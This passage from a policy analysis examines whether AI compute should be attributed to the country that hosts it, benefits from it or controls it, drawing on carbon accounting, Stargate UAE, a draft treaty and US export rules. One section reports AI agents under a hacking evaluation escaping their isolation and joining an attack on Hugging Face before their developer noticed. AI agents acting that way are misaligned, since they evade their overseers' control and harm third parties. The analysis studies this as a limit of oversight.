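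But H has all this leverage only over the owner. The developer from D has no building in H and would lose only the chips it rents there. If it has saved the model and can find 70,000 available chips in another country, it can continue there. H may also be reluctant to act, because it probably competed for the investment and wants more. A small country might lack the specialists to judge whether a half-trained model is dangerous, and would have to take the word of D's regulator or the developer.

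Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to host more compute, but they acknowledge that the host "does not automatically control the models trained there" and that foreign-owned data centres still depend on foreign companies for chips and software updates. The Oxford study likewise gives its highest level of sovereignty only to countries whose own companies run the data centres on their territory, and only the United States, China and a few European countries qualify.

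A location rule can also create bad incentives. If a high entry brought strict duties, owners would prefer to build in countries outside the agreement, much as a carbon price can push steelmaking abroad. If a high entry brought influence, governments might subsidise data centres mainly to raise their totals. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare large hosts to OPEC's oil producers and suggest that even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute would give a country leverage if it could credibly threaten to switch that compute off.

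### Charging those who gain

Supporters of the benefit rule first appeal to fairness. H supplies the land, water and electricity, and Hawkins and colleagues point out that data centres also affect the society and environment around them. Nobody who uses the two services lives in H. If an international fund for AI safety charged $1,000 a year for each H100-equivalent, H would pay $100 million under the location rule. Under the benefit rule, H would pay nothing, D would pay $35 million, J $30 million, U $14 million and the others a combined $21 million.

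The rule also helps identify which countries lack access to compute. The Decoder describes Kenyan start-ups that rent capacity abroad and work at night, when it costs less. A location account would assign their compute to another country, so Kenya would look the same as a country where nobody had access. A fund that handed out computing time would need to distinguish between the two.

Attribution by benefit suits inference fairly well. If people in J stopped using the translation service, the company from E would need fewer chips, just as the Indian mill would make less steel if German builders stopped ordering it. J's demand causes the computing, so assigning the 30,000 chips to J makes some sense.

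Training happens before there is any demand to measure, so nobody knows during the run that half of the model's users will be in D and a fifth in U. Whoever keeps the account would have to assign provisional shares and correct them later, and the corrections could be large. If the model became popular in U and U's share of users rose from 20% to 40%, its entry for the training run would double from 14,000 chips to 28,000. If the developer abandoned the model, there would be no users to assign the 70,000 chips to.

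This problem affects much of the industry's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development, which includes training. Half of OpenAI's compute at the end of that year would be about 870,000 H100-equivalents. In 2024, most of the research compute went to experiments instead of final training runs, and many experiments never lead to a product.

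Benefit is also hard to define. Counting users treats a short question the same as a day of automated programming. If each user in D needed four times as many operations as a user elsewhere, D's share would be 80% instead of 50%, and its entry would rise from 35,000 to 56,000. Many users also reach a model through another company's software. If a firm in U built the model into an accounting program and sold it in J, either country could count as the beneficiary. Carbon accountants trace such chains with trade statistics, which don't record AI requests. H also gains taxes and jobs, and O's company earns the rent, but neither country has an entry in the benefit row.

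For managing risk, the main objection to attributing compute by benefit is that users could not have stopped the run. When the test in the second week shows that the model is dangerous, the governments of U and J have no building they can enter and no company they can order to stop. They may suffer the consequences, but so may countries where nobody uses the model, for example if someone uses it to attack a hospital's network there.

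U still has some power because it can close its market. The EU has less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI compute, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, but its AI Act applies to general-purpose models offered in Europe wherever the developer trained them. The prospect of losing a fifth of its users might persuade the developer to test its model more carefully. However, it would have less effect on a developer that intended to keep the model for its own use or publish it for anyone to download.

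### Following whoever directs the work

The control rule assigns duties to the government with authority over the party that can change the outcome. In the second week of the run, D's government can order the developer to stop. The order wouldn't affect the translation service. It is aimed at the whole project, so it would still apply if the developer moved the work to another country, whereas H's order would end only the run in H.

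A control account also counts all of a run's chips in one total when the run uses several sites. If the developer rented another 50,000 chips in country K, a location account would list 70,000 of its chips under H and 50,000 under K. A control account would list all 120,000 under D, which is the relevant figure for how large a model the developer could train. It would also list capacity that companies rent abroad, such as INF Tech's racks in Indonesia, under the country from which they direct it.

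Developers' home countries already have a strong position. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue in *The Compute Coalition* that hosts should have a substantial say, but they concede that the countries with the most advanced developers "have the first claim on setting the rules". This is notable because the paper is mainly a case for building data centres.

Some who favour control have the cloud company's country in mind rather than the tenant's. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) focuses on cloud companies, most of which are American, and argues that US regulation of them is a useful way to manage AI risks. In the example, O's government could order the owner to suspend the developer, and the owner has the technical means to do it. But the developer could then look for another cloud company, and H might object to foreign orders about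 a data centre on its territory. Richardson and colleagues expect the United States would have to negotiate such claims with host countries, as it did under the CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data that American companies store abroad.

A serious weakness of the control rule is that D's government may not want to act. The developer might be D's leading company, and the government might want to protect its lead over foreign rivals. D would then have an incentive to under-report, and foreign officials would find a rental contract harder to check than a building.

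H's records would help check D's declaration. Suppose D declares that its developer rents 40,000 chips in H, but the operator has told H's government that it rents 70,000 to a company from D. The difference gives other governments a reason to ask questions. Neither record is enough alone, because H's officials can count the chips but may not know what the chips are being used to train, while D's officials may know about the training but have a reason not to disclose it.

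People could reasonably support attributing compute by control when it assigns duties but oppose it when it assigns voting rights. The five developers in Epoch AI's data on use are all American, so a control account would attribute most of their compute to the United States. Other countries would probably welcome that if attribution brought duties. But if it brought votes in an international body, the United States would gain even more influence, and countries that host or use the compute would have very little.

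### Whether the differences from carbon lead to control

Compute differs from carbon in three ways that might determine whether to attribute it by location, benefit or control. Its risk is concentrated in single runs, its uses can be harmless or dangerous, and it moves quickly.

The concentration of risk counts heavily against the benefit rule. That rule divides the 70,000 training chips among D, U and other countries, and the largest share is 35,000. An official who saw only the national totals could not tell that 70,000 chips had worked on one model. The control rule keeps the run in one entry, and so does the location rule if all the chips are in one country. If the register labelled chips with the run they served, officials could reassemble a divided run under any of the rules. The concentration of risk is therefore a strong reason to record runs, but a weaker reason to assign them to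 D.

With dual use, more than one party may be responsible, because users can turn a finished model to purposes its developer didn't choose. If a criminal in U uses the model to attack a hospital, U's police may be in the best position to make an arrest. The figure of 14,000 chips in U's column wouldn't help them, because the attack might have taken a few minutes of computing and ordinary users would account for the rest. So the benefit rule works badly here too, but the developer isn't always the right party to hold responsible.

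Fast movement causes the least trouble for tracking the location of large clusters and more for tracking their tenants, who can change overnight. It causes the most trouble for the benefit rule, because data on users is available only after the model's release and may keep changing for years.

All three differences make benefit a poor guide to the risk from training, but they don't help us choose between location and control. If every developer had to train its models at home, on chips belonging to a company from its own country, H, O and D would be the same country. That country would be assigned the same 70,000 training chips whether we counted by location, ownership or control. The three differences would remain, because a large run would still be riskier than a hundred small ones, its purpose could still be dangerous and the chips could still change tenants within a day.

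Location and control give different answers because a tenant can direct the work from another country, which happens less with steel. The Indian mill's furnaces and managers are usually in the same place, so India's government has authority over both, even if the mill has a foreign parent. A territorial carbon account therefore works fairly well as an account of control. In the compute example, H has authority over the building, but the people who choose the training data and decide when to stop training are in D.

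Remote direction shows that the two rules can disagree, but not which is better. The argument for control also needs the premise that duties should fall on whoever can change the outcome. That premise is sensible for preventing harm, but it could apply to steel too, so it doesn't depend on any special property of compute. It also leaves a role for H, because H can stop the run on its own territory, even if only for a while. D has the better claim when the developer could easily move and D's government is willing to act. If chips are scarce or D refuses to intervene, H may be the only country that can act in time.

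### Which rule for which job

Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the relevant level of compute sovereignty depends on what a government wants to achieve. The choice between location, benefit and control in a national account also depends on that aim.

For limits on dangerous training, the main entry should be D's 70,000, labelled with the run, and D should have to tell H about the run. An inspector needs H's 100,000, whoever the tenants are. A cost-sharing fund could apply the benefit rule to J's 30,000 immediately. For training, it could charge D first and adjust the bill after the model's release, as a tax office does with advance payments.

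A government that wants to know how secure its compute supply is would start with location but would need more than that. H has 100,000 chips on its territory, all rented to foreigners. If its hospitals needed some in an emergency, H might be able to requisition them, but the owner in O could withdraw the software and technical support that keep them running. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that countries relying on foreign compute could lose access in a crisis. H would therefore want to record the owner and the tenants alongside its total.

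Governments wouldn't need four separate inventories for this. They could keep one register with a line for each large contract:

| Chips | Host | Owner | Tenant | Work | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 | H | O | D | Training run 1 | D 50%, U 20%, others 30% (added after release) |
| 30,000 | H | O | E | Inference | J 100% |

These two lines are enough to calculate all four rows of the first table. Officials would have to choose one column before adding anything up, because the 70,000 chips attributed to D as tenant are also among the 100,000 attributed to H as host.

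The hardest part would probably be persuading companies to fill it in. According to TIME, Oxford researchers who made an earlier map of compute found that cloud providers treat the number of chips in each region as "highly confidential information". Governments could keep the individual lines secret and publish only national totals, but if the cluster were the only large one in H, competitors could work out its owner's figure from the national total.

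## Establishing who controls a training run

Under the control rule, the register's tenant column must name whoever directs the training run. The rental contract names the company that signed it, but that company may be acting for another company or sharing decisions with a partner. Companies that report their carbon emissions have dealt with a similar problem for more than twenty years.

### Three tests for companies

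The current edition of the GHG Protocol's corporate standard, from 2004, gives a company three ways to decide which emissions are its own. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Determine Organizational Boundaries* summarises them. Under equity share, a company counts a plant's emissions in proportion to its stake in the plant. Under financial control, it counts all the emissions if it can direct the plant's financial and operating policies for its own economic benefit, and otherwise none. Under operational control, it counts all the emissions if it has full authority over how the plant operates, and otherwise none, even if it owns part of the plant.

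Suppose a steelworks emits a million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. One company owns 60% of it, and another owns 40% and runs the plant.

| Test | Owner of 60% | Owner of 40%, which runs the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Equity share | 600,000 | 400,000 |
| Financial control, held by the majority owner | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Financial control, held jointly | 600,000 | 400,000 |
| Operational control | 0 | 1,000,000 |

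The table has two rows for financial control because joint venture partners often agree to share it. When they do, each partner counts its equity share, according to *Setting Organizational Boundaries*, guidance from Climate Leaders, an earlier US government programme.

Each row adds up to a million tonnes, but the partners don't have to choose the same row. If the majority owner had sole financial control and used that test while its partner used operational control, each would report the full million. If they swapped tests, neither would report anything. Double counting would matter a great deal under a binding cap, though Climate Leaders says it may not matter in voluntary reports as long as each company discloses its method.

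The best test depends on what the figures are for. Climate Leaders prefers control for judging performance, because managers can be held responsible only for what they control, and equity share for estimating financial liability. According to EPA, operational control is the most common choice, and the tests differ most for equipment on an operating lease, an ordinary rental in which the owner keeps the risks and rewards of ownership. A company that rents equipment this way counts none of the equipment's emissions under equity share or financial control, but usually counts all of them under operational control. The French developer's rental of the Norwegian chips closely resembles an operating lease, so only operational control would put the chips in its account.

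Carbon accounting has a test of control for companies, so the analogy with compute fails less for companies than for countries. National inventories count emissions regardless of who directs the operation that produces them. The operational control approach assigns all of an operation's emissions to the company that directs it, however little of it that company owns.

Besides the extra step from the company to a state, the test would need to apply to a training run instead of a whole plant, because a run and the data centre hosting it can have different controllers. For example, the American cloud company may set the policies for the machines in Norway, while the French developer decides what the run does.

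### What the current revision would change

GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025) proposes changing these tests. It would drop equity share, which only 2% of companies reporting through the disclosure organisation CDP used in 2023. Companies would have to use a control test, preferably financial control, under which they would count whatever they consolidate in their financial statements. Operational control would remain an alternative, and would also serve as a separate, additional disclosure where financial control gives an incomplete picture.

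In the steelworks example, a majority owner that consolidates the plant in its accounts would report the full million tonnes. If the partners shared financial control and neither consolidated the plant, neither would count its emissions as direct. They would report 600,000 and 400,000 tonnes under investments, a category of indirect emissions.

The proposed definition of operational control suits compute better than the old one. It would replace "full authority" over operating policies with the "power or practical ability" to direct or implement policies, processes or daily activities, especially those that affect emissions, regardless of legal ownership. If several parties are involved, the one with the greatest power or ability would count as the controller. This would be a reasonable first draft of a control test for compute if "emissions" were replaced with "the training of the model".

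The preference for financial control, however, would be a bad fit. A 145-day rental of chips would probably be too short to appear on the French developer's balance sheet, even if accountants treated it as a lease rather than a service. The developer could therefore direct a very large run and report none of that compute in its main total.

The working group has noticed this weakness in carbon accounting. In the GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes* (2026), one member warned that companies could lower their reported emissions by leasing equipment instead of owning it. In an indicative poll on leased assets, 13 of 42 members wanted to follow the balance sheet, 9 wanted to follow the right to use the asset, 12 wanted the method to depend on the control test the company had chosen, and 8 abstained. Another member asked how to divide emissions when an asset has an owner, a leaseholder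 and an end user, as in the Norwegian case, but the secretariat left that question for later.

None of this is final. The GHG Protocol now plans to consult the public on a joint standard with the International Organization for Standardization in the second quarter of 2027 and publish it in the last quarter of 2028 (GHG Protocol, 2026).

### Four questions about a run

For compute, an official could find out who can start, change or stop the training run, and who can take away the model weights. The official would then ask which state can compel each of these parties to act.

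Starting a run takes chips, code, data and a decision to spend the money. The rental contract shows who obtained the chips, and the cloud company's records show whose account submitted the job. The best evidence of control is who changes the run by choosing different data, adjusting the training method or training for longer, because these decisions determine what the model will be able to do.

Being able to stop a training run is weaker evidence of control, because the cloud company, the landlord and the host government can all do it, and none of them could normally make the run produce a different model. The register should record that they have a veto, even though they don't direct the work.

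Stopping the run may not have a lasting effect if the developer has a saved copy of the weights, since the developer can continue training elsewhere. If the only copy is on the Norwegian machines and the cloud company holds the keys to it, the developer can't move the run elsewhere without the company's help. Once training ends, whoever has the weights can decide where the model runs and whether to release it.

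A workable rule would attribute the run to the party that can both start and change it, and list the others as holding a veto or a copy. In the Norwegian case, that party is the French developer. France can compel the developer as long as its managers and assets are in France.

### Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE, a data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi, is a harder case. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists OpenAI as the user and the Emirati company G42 as the likely owner of the chips. On 18 November 2026, Epoch AI showed no compute in operation but projected 253,000 H100-equivalents and 200 megawatts for December. That would be 25 times the Norwegian cluster. At 40% of peak speed, it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in less than six days. The projection is uncertain because Epoch AI's latest satellite image was a year old. According to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus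 stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026), an executive of Khazna, which is building the site, said in August that the company had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and would hand over capacity to customers this year.

EnterpriseAM, a business news service, reported in 2025 that G42 would build the cluster and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. The answers below assume that these roles still hold and that OpenAI trains a model at the site. They are inferences from the announced roles, because the contracts aren't public.

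| Question | Party | State that can compel it |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start the run? | OpenAI, once the chips are available | United States |
| Who can change it? | OpenAI | United States |
| Who can stop it? | OpenAI, Oracle, G42 and Khazna | United States for OpenAI and Oracle; UAE for G42, Khazna and anything on the site |
| Who can take away the weights? | OpenAI, and perhaps whoever administers the machines | United States; UAE if it seizes the machines and can read them |

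The 253,000 H100-equivalents would count as American if compute were attributed by control, but as Emirati if it were attributed by location or ownership. OpenAI may also use the site mainly to answer requests. EnterpriseAM reports that the site is meant to serve a 2,000-mile radius that could reach half the world's population, so attributing compute to the countries that benefit from it would divide the chips among dozens of them.

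The control entry could change even if the hardware stayed the same. Gulf officials hoped that American chips would let companies such as G42 train their own leading models, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*. If G42 trained one on the same machines, it would be the party that could start and change the run, so the control entry would belong to the UAE. Control therefore has to be established for each run rather than once for the whole site.

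Export licences give the United States another form of control over the project. Sales of advanced chips to the UAE needed American approval, according to Just Security. An earlier licence covered only chips that American companies would operate there, with none for G42, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for G42 itself and attached security and reporting requirements, but the detailed terms don't appear to be public. Microsoft has described the conditions of its own UAE licences in equally general terms, as strong requirements on cybersecurity, national security and other technology matters, according to Middle East Eye.

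Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025) expected about 100,000 Nvidia chips in the first phase, so G42's 35,000 would be roughly a third of that. The rest would need further approvals, for G42 or for an American partner. Epoch AI says reported agreements may let G42, Oracle or both buy 100,000 chips a year. The licences therefore give Washington leverage over how the site grows, but much less over a training run already under way, because blocking new shipments doesn't switch off installed chips.

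Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, reports that the full campus, of which Stargate is the first part, could use as much electricity as a quarter of current demand. It couldn't operate without the government's cooperation, which gives the host its own leverage. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, relays a Reuters report that the country is replacing the single campus with smaller, hardened sites after Iran named it as a target. If the new sites are in the UAE, the location entry would stay the same, but inspectors would have more buildings to visit.

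### Territory, jurisdiction and control in treaties

In the table, the UAE's authority rests on territory, and American authority over OpenAI and Oracle rests on nationality. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons goes beyond both. It requires each country without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, meaning inspections and accounts of nuclear material, on all peaceful nuclear activities on its territory, "under its jurisdiction, or carried out under its control anywhere".

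The formula prevents a country from escaping safeguards by moving its work abroad. For compute, it would cover an Emirati government project on rented chips in France. It may not cover a private company's run, because "its control" means the state's control. The United States can regulate OpenAI, but OpenAI directs its own training. G42 is a less clear case because Gulf Today calls it state-backed and Middle East Eye calls it state-owned. The UAE might therefore be responsible for G42's runs abroad, even if it wouldn't be responsible for those of an ordinary Emirati company. A compute treaty would do better to name private developers explicitly.

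The formula defines where duties apply and allows them to overlap. Safeguards agreements therefore also specify when responsibility for exported nuclear material passes from one country to the other, so that one of them always accounts for it. A compute register would need an equivalent rule for when one tenant hands over to the next.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty on AI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Article I of their draft obliges each party to prevent such development within its "borders and jurisdictions". Article IV forbids a party to conduct training runs above 10^24 FLOP or to permit them by "any entity within its jurisdiction". None of the draft's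 20 definitions explains what jurisdiction covers.

The draft regulates chips mostly by location. Under Article V, each party has 120 days to gather every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents within its jurisdiction into declared facilities and to submit a register of them. It must then update the register at least every 90 days. Entries must give the location, type, quantity and connections of the chips, with serial numbers where available. Before transferring any chips, a party must give 14 days' notice and wait for approval from the treaty's technical body.

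Norway would therefore register the 10,000 chips. The required details don't include the tenant, so the change from a French to a Japanese developer on 1 July wouldn't change the entry. The new tenant would instead be revealed by the draft's rule that parties report any run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts. The Norwegian cluster could reach that threshold in about 21 minutes, so almost any serious training would require a report.

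If the French developer wanted to do a run of 10^24 FLOP, the most the draft allows, France would have to report it because the developer is a French company. Norway would probably have to report it too, because the developer would be acting on Norwegian territory. Inspectors representing the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing at the site, even if neither country had any chips, companies or users involved.

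This overlap is useful for a ban, because Norway still has a duty to act if France doesn't, and a run reported twice is harder to hide. The draft wouldn't work as it stands for sharing out a quota, because it doesn't determine whether the run would count against France's allowance or Norway's.

### Where control is hard to establish

Two partners may share control so evenly that neither has the greatest power. Suppose the French developer and a Japanese company must both approve every change to the training. Carbon accounting has a gap here. If a joint operation sets its own policies, Climate Leaders says, the partners with joint financial control report none of its emissions under operational control. A compute treaty could require the partners to name one of them as responsible before the run begins. If they didn't name one, France and Japan would both have full duties, and each would count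 half the chips in its national total. The register should still show a single run, because splitting it would hide its size.

Shell companies are a bigger problem. A firm in Singapore with one director could sign the contract while engineers in another country write the code. A rule based on the ultimate parent, like the American one, works here if the chain of ownership is visible. If it isn't, the four questions would still help, because the official would look at whose staff submit jobs and approve changes. But that evidence is in private records and could take months to collect. A six-day run would be over long before then, so cloud companies would have to identify the people behind a large tenant before giving it any chips.

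Several states may also have valid claims on the same developer. If the French company's engineers worked in London, France could give orders to the company and Britain to the engineers. Both could have a duty to prevent a forbidden run, but the account would need a rule for assigning the run to one of them. It would be sensible to choose the country where the staff who can change the run are based, since a company can move its registered office more easily than a few hundred engineers. Conflicting orders are harder to deal with. A treaty could give priority to an order to stop the run until an international body decides, although a rival government might use that power to delay a competitor.

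Overlapping claims don't have to cause double counting. If each training run had a unique identification number, France and Norway could both report the same run and the total would still include it only once. Without such a number, an official might mistake two reports of the same 10^24 FLOP run for two separate runs, especially if the governments used different names for the developer.

Often nobody outside the project knows who the operator is. Richardson and colleagues couldn't identify one for more than half of the foreign data centre projects in their data. The simplest response is to attribute unidentified compute to the host until the host shows who directs it. The host can demand the contracts, so it is in the best position to find out. This works if having more compute attributed to it brings the host duties, but if it brought votes or prestige, the host would have a reason not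 to ask.

Openly released weights are the hardest difficulty to answer. The register can list the original run under its developer and later training as new runs under whoever directs them. Scher and colleagues take a similar approach. They estimate that between 50 and 100 models existing by mid-2025 had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of these were already available to download. They accept that nobody can stop people from using the downloadable models and try only to prevent large modifications, by limiting further training to 10^23 FLOP. But 16 H100s, the largest cluster their draft leaves unmonitored, could perform that many operations in roughly ten weeks. Smaller changes, and simply running the model, may involve thousands of controllers, and no government could compel them all.

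### One account or separate entries

These difficulties make it risky to assign each run to a single country and discard the rest of the information. A single assignment gives every run an owner, makes the totals add up, and stops governments from claiming that another was responsible. But it also forces officials to settle the hardest question, who controls the run, before they record anything. While the United States and the UAE argued about Stargate, the record would contain either an unsupported answer or nothing.

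Separate entries for host, operator and tenant, like the register's columns, avoid that problem. For Stargate, the UAE would enter the site and its 253,000 H100-equivalents, and the United States would enter Oracle as an operator and OpenAI as both operator and tenant. A dispute over who directed a run wouldn't change those facts. The drawbacks are more paperwork and a risk that each government leaves responsibility for the run to the others.

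Corporate carbon reports already overlap. The tonne of carbon dioxide that a steel mill reports as a direct emission also appears in its customer's report as an indirect one. The categories are separate, so nobody should add them together. GHG Protocol is considering going further, with several statements side by side and no netting between them. A compute register could keep all three entries and mark one as accountable for the run, so that only marked entries count towards a quota.

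### Regulating the developer

Developers carry out many training runs, and establishing who controls each one is a lot of work. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful AI instead of individual models or uses. The rules would apply to a company based on characteristics such as its annual spending on AI research or compute. They estimate that this would cover five to ten firms in the United States. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, partly because their products change too quickly for rules about each one.

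Like Caputo, they argue that training compute is becoming a poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, outperformed many larger ones at coding and mathematics but almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP. They also raise a new problem for deciding what belongs to a run. Suppose a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses it to train a second model below the threshold. Regulators would have to decide whether the second model inherits the first one's status, and jurisdictions might disagree.

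Regulating developers instead of individual training runs would make control easier to establish in one respect, because a regulator would identify the developer and its home state once, then update the answer when the company was sold or restructured. It would also catch a developer that did ten training runs of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, each below the American threshold. The rules could also cover activities outside any particular run, such as protecting secret algorithms or preventing sabotage by employees.

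Spending is also a proxy. A developer could divide its budget among several affiliates, and an efficient newcomer might build a dangerous model while spending little. Financial control is a poor test for short rentals but works well for affiliates, because a group that consolidates them in its accounts would have to add up their spending. It wouldn't help with the newcomer. Enforcing a treaty that limits the size of runs would also still require information about each large run. The two approaches fit together reasonably well, with the developer bearing the duties and the register showing which runs those duties cover.

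### Authority over a run and restraint of the system

So far in this section, controlling a run has meant having the authority to direct it. A developer may have that authority and still be unable to restrain the AI system it is training or testing. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents that carry out tasks on their own. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but hundreds of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until about a week after the attack, and it then moved to contain them.

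The answers to all four questions would have pointed to OpenAI. It started the test, could change or stop it, and held the weights. The United States could compel the company, so an account based on control would have correctly attributed the computing to the United States. But OpenAI's authority to stop the agents was of little use while it didn't know what they were doing.

A register of training runs would also have missed the incident, because it happened during an evaluation. Rules that apply to the developer as a company could have covered it, for instance by requiring outside checks on how well a test environment isolates the agents. Before a government relies on a developer's promise to stop a run, it should find out how quickly the developer would notice a problem, and whether anyone else, such as the operator or the host, could cut off the system if the developer didn't.

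## A rule in force: US controls on rented compute

No treaty settles who controls a rented cluster, but the United States has started to regulate rented chips partly by who uses them. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, took effect on 19 November 2026. It determines when someone needs American permission to supply advanced chips to data centres abroad, or to rent out chips already there. The rule is a unilateral export control, so it doesn't assign compute to countries or add up totals. But to write it, the US government had to decide how much compute matters, which uses are harmless, what happens when a tenant changes and which companies count as Chinese. Anyone building an account based on control would have to answer the same questions.

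### From destinations to headquarters

US chip controls were initially based on where the chips were sent. Rules from October 2022 required a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. A year later, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), the US extended the requirement to dozens of other countries, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, though its default was to approve most of those licences.

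The 2023 rules also added a headquarters test. From 17 November 2023, exporters needed a licence to send chips almost anywhere if the chips were for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The aim was to stop Chinese groups from buying through their foreign subsidiaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the example of a Chinese cloud provider operating in another country.

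In January 2025, shortly before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced a worldwide licence requirement, with countries sorted into tiers, and a control on the weights of some advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce this "AI Diffusion Rule", and the November 2026 rule formally rescinds it.

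But the AI Diffusion Rule had absorbed the headquarters test for the most powerful chips, so companies asked whether the test had lapsed too. On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) said the test still applied everywhere outside the United States. The guidance didn't mention renting, but it told genuine data centre operators that they could keep using the chips they had "until further notice".

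Congress was meanwhile considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government restrict foreign adversaries' access to chips through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (2026). It had not become law by 18 November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless the Senate passes it and the president signs it first.

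The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule as an interim final rule, so it already applies while the bureau collects comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that government departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

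### Section 744.24

The main provision on rented compute is the new section 744.24 of the export regulations. It applies to anyone who exports advanced chips to a data centre, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. They need a licence if they know the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of compute to or for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a listed country. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' TPP ratings. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 countries plus Macau, among them China, Russia, Iran, Cambodia and Lebanon.

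Each element of the section corresponds to control or to one of the three differences between compute and carbon:

| Element | Issue it addresses |
|---|---|
| More than 12 million aggregate TPP | Concentration |
| One data centre or several linked ones | Concentration |
| Headquarters or ultimate parent in a listed country | Control |
| Later changes of use | Movement |
| Exemption for commercial recommender systems | Dual use |

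**The threshold.** The threshold equals about 750 H100s, at 16,000 TPP each. Dividing it by 16 bits gives their speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17

If the chips run at 40% of that speed for a year (3.15 × 10^7 seconds), they perform:

7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

That is just below the EU's threshold of 10^25 and less than a tenth of California's 10^26. In 8-bit arithmetic, which the Norwegian examples assume, the same chips would be twice as fast and pass the EU's threshold in a little over six months.

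The US threshold is far below the scale of the largest training runs. WilmerHale calls it notably low and points out that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice that amount without a licence, as a low-volume order. The Bureau of Industry and Security mentions running models as well as training them, and a low threshold is easier to defend if the government wants to limit both.

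But the threshold measures capacity, not how long the tenant has it. A supplier needs a licence to rent a Chinese start-up 800 H100s for a week, enough for about 2 × 10^23 operations at the same 16-bit speed. Under this section, it doesn't need one to rent the start-up 700 for three years, even though that is enough for about 2.6 × 10^25 operations, more than a hundred times as many.

Compute rented at linked data centres counts together towards the threshold. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that data centres count as linked if their connections let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. If a Chinese company rents 400 H100s in Norway and another 400 in Sweden from an operator that runs the two sites as one system, the total is 12.8 million TPP, so the operator needs a licence.

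However, the tenant could rent 700 chips from each of five unconnected operators. It would then have 3,500 H100s, though they would be less useful for a single large run, and the operators might not know about each other.

The rule also doesn't clearly resolve whether an operator has to combine separate customers' compute, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. If a hundred Chinese start-ups each rent ten H100s from the same data centre, together they have 16 million TPP, but none of them could train a large model with its share. Counting them together would measure total Chinese use instead of how concentrated that use is.

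**Headquarters and ultimate parent.** The 10,000 Norwegian chips have a combined rating of about 160 million TPP, 13 times the threshold. As long as the developer renting them is a French company with French owners, section 744.24 doesn't require a licence. If a group in Shanghai bought the developer, the American cloud company would need a licence to keep supplying it, because the rule has no exception for American operators. The section doesn't seem to cover chips inside the United States, since nobody has exported them, so a Chinese company could apparently rent the same number in Virginia without triggering it.

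The words "to or for" extend the section beyond the tenant. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, it applies if the French developer trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in training them or merely provides models to one. Training a model for a customer is close to control, since the customer may decide what the model should do. Providing a finished model is closer to the benefit rule. If the French chatbot had a Chinese bank among its customers, someone would have to decide how much of the cluster served the bank. If the cluster were divided by share of requests, the chips serving listed companies would exceed 12 million TPP once those companies made more than 7.5% of the requests.

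Suppose a company from Shanghai becomes the next tenant in Norway on 1 July. The chips stay in their racks, but the bureau treats the change to a restricted use as a transfer within Norway, so the American cloud company needs a licence before the contract starts. The requirement applies to whoever has the chips, even if they had no part in the original export. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn the buyer about this requirement in writing, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

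The rule handles one kind of movement well, because a change of tenant has legal consequences. But it leaves no general record. If a Japanese developer replaced the French one, nobody would have to tell the bureau.

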